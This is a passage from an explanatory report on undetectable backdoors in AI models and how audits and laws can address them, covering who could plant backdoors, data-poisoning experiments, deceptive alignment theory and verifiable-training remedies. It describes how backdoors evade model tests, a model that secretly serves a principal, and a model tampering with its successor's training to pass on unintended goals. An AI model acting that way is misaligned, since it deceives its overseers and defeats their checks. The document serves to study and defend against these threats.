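| Illinois: annual audit of compliance | The developer followed a procedure | No |
| Illinois: assess whether a model crosses a danger threshold | Someone measured a capability | Only if the developer concludes that the model could never do more |
| Illinois: apply mitigations | A safeguard reduced a risk | Only for a safeguard that works by finding backdoors |
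| Illinois: make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Depends on the statement | Yes, if the statement denies hidden behaviour and the auditor relies on model tests |
| California SB 813: voluntary audit of internal controls | The developer followed a procedure | No |
| California AB 1405: registration and signed reports | The auditor followed a procedure | No |
| EU Article 15(5): measures against poisoning | A safeguard reduced a risk | Only for detection by testing the model |
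| EU Article 55: evaluation and adversarial testing | Someone measured a capability | Only if the provider treats a clean result as proof of absence |
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice: security | The developer followed a procedure and reduced a risk | No |

### Do the rules presume more than they state?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) read the rules differently in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that governments increasingly demand evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while assessors mostly have tests of a model's behaviour. They point out that a model that conceals an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. If they are right about what the rules demand, premise 1 is closer to the truth than the wording of the statutes suggests.

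Unlike a backdoor, a hidden objective might arise in training without anyone planting it or holding a key, and the cryptographic theorems don't cover that case. But both arguments assume a property that tests don't detect, so they raise the same question about what the law requires.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, standards and guidelines that 13 jurisdictions introduced after 2019, and the other four are there for comparison, including a California bill that the governor vetoed. They coded each instrument in four steps:

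1. What does it explicitly require developers to document, test or produce?
2. What would have to be true of the model for that requirement to make sense?
3. What kind of evidence does it accept?
4. What level of access does that evidence assume?

One analysis defines the **audit gap** as the distance between the level of access that independent evaluators routinely get (*V*) and the level that the evidence assumes (*A*). It rates an instrument green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access or tools that evaluators don't currently have at scale. None of the seven instruments it discusses in detail was fully green. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, did best because its tests cover only properties that can be observed in a system's behaviour, such as robustness to specified inputs.

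Seth and Sankarapu rank access from behavioural (their term for black-box) through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box to access by the state. Casper and colleagues, whose categories they use, leave outside-the-box access off the scale. One difficulty with the ranking is that a higher level of access doesn't always mean better evidence. In the Illinois example, even full access to the weights would not give an auditor the approval log.

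The coding of California's SB 53 raises a more serious problem. Under step 1, Seth and Sankarapu list a report on catastrophic-risk assessments and a 15-day window for reporting incidents. Under step 2, they infer that developers must be able to establish several properties, including the absence of precursors to loss of control, well enough to make the report meaningful. Under steps 3 and 4, they find that the law accepts the developer's own reports, based only on behavioural and outside-the-box access. They code the law red because nobody can verify "absence of hidden objectives" with that access.

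Seth and Sankarapu consider hidden objectives only when they choose the colour, not in step 1 or in the list of properties under step 2. The EU's Article 55 has the same access code as SB 53 but is rated amber, as are the South Korean and Indian instruments. SB 53's red rating must therefore come from what Seth and Sankarapu think a meaningful risk report would have to prove, rather than from the evidence that the law accepts.

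The law only requires a large developer to describe how it approaches certain safety matters, follow that description and summarise its assessments. The California Legislature's digest of the bill refers to "summaries of any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can comply by reporting that its tests found no sign of hidden objectives and that such tests can miss them.

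Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge much of this. They separate what satisfies the law from what an outsider could verify, and say that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains. They also acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. One of the four was SB 53, which they describe as having no civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. They tested whether their overall result would hold if they changed the colours of doubtful rows, but kept the disputed assumption that the instruments make claims of absence.

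Applying the same four steps to the Illinois law, which came after the inventory, leads to a different result. The law explicitly requires an audit of compliance. Such an audit depends on the company having done things that leave honest records, not on any particular fact about the inside of the model. The evidence is mostly documents and interviews, and the statute gives auditors a right to the materials they need. On paper, the compliance claim is rated green. It would be red only if someone treated the audit as a verdict on the model.

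Seth and Sankarapu are right that people will read audits that way. They distinguish their audit gap from the older expectations gap in financial auditing because theirs is meant to measure what a statute presumes, not what the public expects. For SB 53, though, the gap they found looks much more like the older one. The demand for proof of absence comes from readers who want to know whether a model is safe, and a bare statement that a company passed its audit encourages them to think the audit established that it is.

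Proposed remedies include evidence from inside the model, for example from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. But a probe must be trained on examples of the behaviour it detects, and an auditor who does not know the trigger has no examples of what a backdoor does.

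They also propose that legal texts state what each kind of evidence can establish, and separate properties that tests can measure from claims that something is absent. This would help with backdoors too. An Illinois auditor could already do this in the report's description of the audit's methods, by stating that the audit covered the company's controls and did not establish that the model is free of backdoors.

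## Who could plant such a backdoor

Premise 3 of the futility argument is that the trainer may be adversarial and able to plant an undetectable backdoor. This requires someone who wants the backdoor and controls the parts of training that the proofs rely on. An attacker needs control of the finished model to plant the signature backdoor. The Fourier-features and ReLU backdoors work only in the right kind of model, and the attacker must control the random numbers.

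| Candidate | What they control | Do the theorems apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Code, random numbers, data and weights | Yes if auditors can only query the model. If auditors read the weights, only for the kinds of model the white-box theorems cover |
| An employee | Whatever the job gives access to | As for the leadership, if the job includes the random numbers or the finished model |
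| An outside training contractor | Code, random numbers and weights, and sometimes the data | Yes, with the same limits. This is the case the 2022 theorems describe |
| The supplier of a base model | Everything until delivery, nothing afterwards | Yes for the signature backdoor. Nobody has proved that the white-box backdoors survive the buyer's own training |
| An outsider who can only poison data | A small part of the data | No |
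| A model that helps to train its successor | Whatever the developer lets it write or change | As for an employee, if it plants the backdoor deliberately and keeps the key |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider foreign governments the most likely attackers on advanced AI systems. A government would still have to work through one of these candidates, for example by recruiting an employee or stealing an employee's login. Banerjee and Aarne think profit-seeking criminals are unlikely to try, because ransomware earns more for less effort. That may be true of the largest models, but the example of Snoogle selling loan approvals shows how a backdoor in a smaller model could make money.

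### People inside the company

Executives could plant a backdoor without breaking into anything because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. One precedent the two list is Volkswagen, which agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle allegations that it had cheated in emissions tests. That fraud involved no cryptography, but like an undetectable backdoor, it depended on a product that behaved well when examined.

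An executive might want to do more than control individual decisions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, called the principal, could be a government or an executive at the company. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish such loyalties from basic backdoors because a loyal model would need no trigger and would look for ways to help its principal in many situations. They consider this the most severe long-term threat, although they thought the models of the time were not yet capable of it.

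The theorems cover only secret loyalties that almost never affect behaviour on ordinary inputs. A model that favours its principal in everyday conversations leaves evidence there, however subtle, but one that does so only after receiving a validly signed message may leave none. The position paper argues that defenders can use the fact that a loyalty has a beneficiary. An auditor can list the likely beneficiaries and check whether the model treats them differently from comparable people or organisations. This check won't reveal a loyalty that stays inactive until the model receives a valid signature.

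Engineers have less authority than executives but often more direct access to the training code, data and weights, and their actions attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as moderately likely, since the threat of prosecution deters some people. If the company were training a Fourier-features model, an engineer would only have to replace the random-number generator to plant a backdoor.

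A rogue engineer has a harder task than the trainer in the theorems, because honest colleagues may have copies of the model from before the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about direct changes to the weights, since developers save snapshots during training and would notice a sudden rise in the model's error. That would catch crude changes but not a signature backdoor, which would not raise the error. A mismatched fingerprint would still reveal the change. Controls on who may change what are more useful against this attacker than further tests of the model.

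### Companies that supply models

The theorems best fit an outside contractor like Snoogle. Even if the bank specifies the training method and supplies the data, Snoogle still controls the random numbers. If Snoogle also chooses the method, it can pick one that a white-box theorem covers, and the bank has no stated honest method to compare the result with.

But this is also a case for which neither the Illinois law nor the EU's conformity assessment requires an independent audit.

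The supplier of a base model could plant a backdoor before the buyer trains the model further. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this training if the buyer uses gradient descent. Backdoors without any proof behind them can survive too. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, a backdoor inserted before a developer's own clean training partly survived it. An auditor could find all of an honest buyer's procedures in order and still miss a backdoor that came with the base model, so the audit would have to extend to the supplier.

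### Outsiders who can only poison data

Anyone can publish text and hope that a developer will train a model on it. Publishing text doesn't let them control the random numbers used in training, so they can't plant the white-box backdoors described in 2022. The signature backdoor needs an exact verification procedure inside the model, and no theorem shows that ordinary training would produce one from examples. A network trained on many examples of a trigger is more likely to learn to recognise that trigger, and anyone who discovers the trigger can copy it. The poisoned examples also remain in the training data, where an auditor can look for them.

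Data poisoning therefore falls short of the proven constructions, but it can still work. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text.

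Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

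Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked in models of every size they tested. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger typically raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. When they poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models instead, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

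The experiment has several limits:

- Writing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, notes that earlier work had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards.
- Nobody knows whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne go too far when they take the result to suggest that a few samples can poison language models "of any size".
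- Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further clean training slowly weakened it.
- An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing 250 of them.

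In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since partly answered the question about survival. They poisoned only the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived, and it worked more often in the larger models. In the main runs they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, a much larger share than in the earlier experiment. However, the largest model sometimes responded to the trigger even when they had poisoned far less of the data.

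An outsider may thus be able to plant a backdoor that routine tests miss, but neither experiment shows that every efficient test would miss it, as undetectability requires. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. A provably undetectable backdoor would remove much of this advantage. When an outsider poisons the data, the developer is also a victim and has good reason to help the auditor search. Checking only that the developer followed its stated training method would not reveal the poisoning, so the audit must also cover where the data came from.

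### A model that helps to train its successor

Banerjee and Aarne include AI systems among the possible attackers because AI companies already use their models to write code, and many want to use them to automate AI research. A model with goals its developer didn't intend might tamper with the next model's training to pass those goals on. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they thought models probably couldn't do this but might be able to in the near future.

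The theorems don't require the adversarial trainer to be human. A model that could edit the training code would be in much the same position as a rogue engineer. But it would need to store the backdoor key somewhere it or its successor could read later, and the proofs don't guarantee that the key would stay hidden there. A model might not need a key just to pass on its goals. It could alter the training data instead, and then the theorems would not apply.

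### If audits exist because nobody trusts developers

An opponent of audits could object that assuming the developer is honest begs the question, because lawmakers require audits so that they don't have to take developers at their word. The objection is valid but limited. An executive can do everything the theorems require to plant a backdoor, and an auditor who rules this out in advance isn't giving independent assurance.

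But people have many reasons to distrust a company besides cryptographic sabotage. Its staff may skip a test to meet a launch date, describe a poor result too generously or lose track of where a dataset came from. These failures can happen without anyone planning them, and all of them can leave evidence that an auditor can find.

Commercial pressure can also distort a model without anybody giving an order. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argue that AI companies may bias their models towards what the government wants because they expect quicker approval or better contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The government also controls export licences for chips and can bring competition cases against the companies.

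It is hard to prove that carelessness and pressure are more common than cryptographic sabotage, because no one can count undetectable backdoors. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. A better argument for the claim is that a dishonest company has easier options than cryptography, such as withholding records. If the auditor can only query the model, a long secret password is enough to trigger a backdoor. Cryptography is worth the effort mainly when the auditor already has good access and uses it well. Most audits do not yet meet that standard, and until they do, most of what they miss will have simpler causes.

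The auditor may also have an interest in a backdoor. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US bodies able to evaluate the most advanced models all belong to the executive branch, which could want a model that is secretly loyal to it and has the leverage to obtain one. They want Congress to create a separate evaluator. A company pressured by an official to build in a hidden objective could then reply that the evaluator would detect it. The theorems show that no evaluator can guarantee detection through model tests alone. A realistic chance of exposure might still deter the official, especially since the employees who carried out the order could reveal it.

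### Hidden goals that nobody planted

One form of the hidden objectives that concerned Seth and Sankarapu is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system could learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. This poses much the same difficulty for an auditor as a backdoor, because the model behaves well on nearly every input the auditor is likely to try.

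Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, developed this comparison into a formal theory in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a fully cooperative model as the original and a deceptive one as its backdoored version. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating, and the training process corresponds to the attacker.

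Their defender has an easier task than an auditor who must judge a whole model. It receives one particular input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The game has four steps, for a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
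4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. It can read the function in full.

The defender has a chance because the trigger in step 2 is chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original.

### When the defender can win

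With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in VC(*F*).

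The defender's winning strategy is to rebuild the original function. The defender takes a sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers and uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input whose answer the backdoor changed. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the proof shows that a defender using samples of roughly 200,000 inputs has at least about a 98.5 per cent chance of winning.

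This strategy can take far too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can use it to make the predictions. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches an answer 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a deep answer, so the defender can count the tests and reject the input if there are too many.

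If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random, and replaces it with one that differs only on the trigger. Because the answers look random, the defender cannot work out the right answer for the trigger, and the obfuscation hides that the program treats one input differently. A neural network can compute whatever such a circuit computes, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. Efficient defences might still work for the networks that training produces.

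Christiano and colleagues point out the main flaw in their own analogy. The trigger in the game is random, but in deceptive alignment it would depend on what the model had learned about the difference between training and use. This undermines the rebuilding strategy, because a defender who trains a new model to check the old one might reproduce the process that caused the deception. The researchers are more hopeful about methods that examine how the function reaches its answer, like the one for decision trees, but they know of few examples.

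### Why the proofs do not transfer to accidents

The undetectability theorems compare models produced by the honest training method, Train, with models produced by Backdoor. A model that becomes deceptive by accident is produced by Train, so an auditor would have to distinguish it from Train's other outputs. The theorems do not address that task.

The proofs also depend on the attacker carefully matching the backdoored model to an honest one, so that any detector would have to solve a hard problem. When a hidden goal arises by accident, nobody has arranged such a match or chosen a secret key, so there is no reason to expect that detecting the goal would require solving a problem of that kind. The trigger would probably also be less obscure, because it would have to occur naturally once people used the model, whereas a valid signature almost never appears by chance.

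Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how trained networks produce their answers. But they note that a developer can see the whole training process, including the data, and that this may be enough to find a trigger even in an obfuscated model. In their construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger.

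Accidental goals may be impossible to detect in practice, even though nobody has proved that they are. The missing proof is also less reassuring if developers use a detector during training and keep adjusting the model until the detector stops flagging it. This could remove the hidden goal, but it could also unintentionally select for versions of the goal that the detector misses.

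## Checking the training process instead of the finished model

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in a finished model may still be able to establish that nobody planted one during training. This reply to the futility argument is largely right, but it fails if the auditor relies on records that the trainer hands over after training.

In the Fourier-features construction, Snoogle follows the prescribed training but tampers with the random numbers, and the backdoor stays hidden even if Snoogle later discloses them. The bank could repeat the whole calculation from complete, accurate records and get the same backdoored weights. To rule out tampering, the bank needs to know where the random numbers came from, and it can't learn that by looking at them.

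### Random numbers the trainer did not choose

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **The verifier supplies the random numbers.** The bank sends them to Snoogle along with the data.
- **The trainer proves that it sampled them correctly.** Snoogle generates the numbers by a method that leaves it no room to choose.
- **Several parties generate them jointly.** A group of servers runs a coin-flipping protocol, which produces random numbers unless all the servers are dishonest.

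All of these work because training is a calculation. For given data *D* and random numbers *r*, and leaving aside small variations between machines, there is only one correct result:

*h* = Train(*D*; *r*).

Under the undetectability theorem, nobody can efficiently tell Snoogle's model from honest models in general. But if Snoogle can't influence *r*, the bank only needs to check whether the file Snoogle delivered matches the file of the one model that *D* and *r* produce.

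A regulator, or anyone else, that supplied the first-layer vectors for every Fourier-features model could plant backdoors by drawing the vectors from the pancake distribution and keeping the key. Joint coin-flipping, which goes back to a 1981 protocol by the cryptographer Manuel Blum, avoids this problem. In a simple version, the bank and Snoogle each pick a random string and send the other a commitment, a sealed version that hides the string but prevents its sender from changing it later. After both have committed, they open the strings and combine them bit by bit. The result is random if either of them chose randomly. If Snoogle dislikes the result and refuses to open its commitment, the bank can treat the refusal as a failed check.

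Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a practical way for a trainer to show that it didn't pick its random numbers. A public generator produces all of them from a short string called a seed, and the trainer has to compute the seed from the training data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*_rand).

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which computes a file's fingerprint, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The trainer may choose *s*_rand, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. Anyone with the data, or only its fingerprints, can recompute *s* and check both the starting weights and the order of the examples. This would also address Cory Doctorow's complaint that a regulator would have to take a trainer's word for that order.

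Choi and colleagues designed the rule to stop trainers from faking a model's history, but it also takes away the freedom Snoogle needs. Snoogle can still try about four billion values of *s*_rand. Suppose that, for a key chosen in advance, one ordinary vector in ten lies close enough to a slice. The chance that all 1,000 vectors in a first layer do so is then 10^−1,000, so four billion attempts would almost certainly fail. The auditor must also read the code that turns the generator's output into starting weights, because Snoogle could tamper there instead.

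Trusted random numbers would stop some of the later constructions too. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their backdoored training differs from honest training only in how it generates the first layer's randomness. Choudhary and colleagues hide their secret in added noise, which could also come from an agreed seed.

These remedies assume that the client has told the trainer how to train the model. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified training handles only a provider of computing power. They say a provider of expertise is "considerably harder to handle" and leave that case for future work. If Snoogle designs the training method, it can prove only that it followed that method. Large AI developers also design their own training, so an auditor would have to judge the method as well as confirm that the developer used it. This is still an improvement over inspecting the finished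 model, because people can read training code far more easily than weights.

### Repeating the whole run

The simplest way to check a calculation is to do it again. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, turn this into a procedure that can settle a dispute:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and fingerprints each saved copy, or checkpoint. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and those results in pairs again, until a single fingerprint represents the entire run.
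2. The auditor repeats the training with the same data, settings and random numbers, and computes a final fingerprint in the same way.
3. If the two final fingerprints differ, the parties compare the fingerprints one level down, and so on, until they find the last checkpoint they agree on. With 10,000 checkpoints this takes about 14 rounds.
4. A judge repeats only the disputed stretch and decides who was wrong.

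A trainer that does not reveal a fingerprint in time fails the audit. The judge can also penalise an auditor who raises a false alarm.

Srivastava and colleagues list undetectable backdoors among the dangers that verifiable training should guard against. Their procedure would expose a signature circuit that Snoogle added without declaring it. But the auditor uses the trainer's random numbers, so the procedure also needs one of the remedies for randomness.

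It also requires both parties to get identical weights, which ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of graphics processor (GPU) split up their sums differently, and over a long training run these differences can lead to quite different weights. Even a single changed bit also changes a fingerprint completely.

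*Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can vary even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. An auditor who only compared outputs might therefore accuse an honest trainer. Developers can force a fixed order of operations, but this slows training considerably and doesn't make different types of GPU produce the same results.

Srivastava and colleagues have both parties calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round to remove small differences between their results. Occasionally two nearly equal values lie on either side of a rounding boundary and round in opposite directions. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. The researchers used this method to reproduce training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.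 Both are much smaller than frontier models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Even if the method scales, somebody has to pay for a second training run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government repeating every run would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

### Checking a sample

Choi and colleagues therefore want auditors to repeat only parts of a training run. The trainer hands over a transcript containing its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the transcript.

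Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the auditor repeats 500, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to every checkpoint. This takes about 5 per cent of the original computing. If the trainer altered one segment, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of choosing it. If the trainer altered 100, the chance of choosing at least one is about

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 per cent.

A trainer who knows this will alter as few segments as possible. If only one segment is altered, the auditor would have to repeat 9,500 segments to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

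The Fourier-features backdoor alters no training segments. Snoogle plants it in the starting weights, so every segment reproduces correctly, and repeating all 10,000 would not reveal it. The auditor must therefore always check the initialisation rather than leave it to random sampling. With an agreed seed, this takes little computation, because the auditor only has to generate the starting weights and compare them with Snoogle's. The auditor must also check that the delivered model matches the last checkpoint, because Snoogle could otherwise add a signature circuit after the final segment.

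Cheaper tests can help the auditor decide which segments to repeat. One is to measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since a sudden jump is suspicious. Another uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of an example *d* by a model with weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on *d*.

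In their experiments, the model's memorisation of each segment of training data peaked at the first checkpoint after that segment. Fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones won't show this pattern. Running their new tests on 1 per cent of the data added only about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. The main experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters and 18 checkpoints, and the tests also worked on models with up to 1 billion parameters.

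The memorisation test can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. Retraining a segment can reveal such data, but only if the data changes the result by more than the normal variation between machines. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights.

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If a trainer secretly added that many, each in a different segment, an auditor who repeated 500 of 10,000 segments would almost certainly repeat at least one that contained a poisoned document. A comparison that tolerates hardware noise would probably miss the extra document, but the exact method would detect it because the fingerprints would differ.

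Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, which developers use in the later stages of training language models. The seed rule requires the data to exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so it produces the data during training.

A regulator may also want proof that a model was never trained on a particular dataset, such as one known to contain poisoned data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to prove this as a question for future research.

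### Proofs that keep the data secret

To repeat a training run, an auditor has to see data and weights that companies guard closely. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer commits to its data and weights, then proves that the stated procedure produced those weights from that data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors request further calculations about a model once it has such a proof.

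A proof of this kind covers every step of training, so a single altered segment has only a negligible chance of going undetected. It still needs trusted random numbers, and it would show which data the trainer used but not whether that data was poisoned.

These proofs take a long time to compute because they have to account for every operation in training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, one of the more practical systems, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a step with 16 inputs. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a run of 18,000 steps would take about six months if the work couldn't be split up. Liang and colleagues consider full proofs impractical for large language models with current techniques.

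Proving a smaller change is much faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights added to the model. Proving one step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the number of added weights, so 10,000 steps would take roughly two to four days. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. A bank that fine-tuned somebody else's base model could prove how it had done so, but the proof would not cover a backdoor already in the base model.

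Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses test questions, and so can't switch models or prepare for the questions. The trainer then proves what score the model achieves on them. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the measured operations.

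The method certifies a test result, although its name suggests a proof of training. A model with an undetectable backdoor could, by definition, receive practically the same certificate as a model without one. A law that accepted "cryptographic proof" without specifying what it must prove could end up requiring only a very reliable test of the finished model.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign an attestation, a statement of which program it ran and on which files. A developer who trained a model in such an environment could give the auditor a signed statement that the weights came from particular code and data. The sealed program could also generate the random numbers used in training.

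This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it depends on the chip being secure. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to test a model instead of to train it. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither has to show its files to the other. The chip runs the test and signs a record linking the model's fingerprint to its score, which then goes into a public log. When people later use the model, the hardware can confirm that their answers come from the audited model.

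Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU leaves out the sealed environment. Based on these prices, the full cost is about 48 times that of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect this to fall to perhaps five times on GPUs with built-in support for sealed environments.

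An attestable audit prevents the simple fraud of submitting one model for audit and selling another. It does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the audited model. If Snoogle's backdoored classifier passed the audit, the hardware would confirm that customers were using that same classifier.

### Controls on people and files

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies guard against a rogue engineer by requiring several people to approve changes to datasets, the filters that clean them and the models the companies release. They also want logs that nobody can edit without detection, storage that lets people add files but not overwrite them, and signed records of each checkpoint with its data sources, settings and test results.

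One proposal is for companies to record where and when they collected each item of training data, which model wrote any synthetic text, and every later change. Companies should also plant known bad samples now and then to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

These controls could also cover random numbers. One team could generate and record the seed before another starts the training run. If an engineer then replaced the random-number generator, the starting weights wouldn't match the recorded seed.

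Controls inside a company are weaker against its executives, who can tell both teams what to do. The company could limit this problem by sending the auditor a fingerprint of its log every day. If executives later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the fingerprints. They could still enter false information when the log is first written, but they would need to plan the deception from the start and keep every later record consistent with it.

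Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the gaps. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Saving a full record of each step would solve this, but it takes enormous storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Keeping teams from knowing each other's work makes it harder for one insider to understand the whole system, but it also concentrates power in the few people who do understand it.

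Even a very accurate data filter could let through enough poisoned text to compromise a large model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. If 250 documents are still enough to poison a model of that size, which nobody has shown, an attacker would have to publish about 250,000, or 1,000 times as many as without the filter. Those 250,000 documents would make up only 0.00029 per cent of the training data, and a government could probably produce them. The calculation also generously assumes that the filter never discards good data.

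### Levels of assurance and international agreements

How much process evidence an auditor gets depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues describe what auditors would see, and what they still could not detect, at each of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are loose, and those for the top two levels are annual.

| Level | What auditors see | What they cannot detect | Cost |
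|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers to queries and a little internal information, typically over a few weeks | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed training runs; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud; problems in anything they did not sample | $1 million or more |
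| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs with "proof of training", any relevant employee | Extremely sophisticated deception using compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars |

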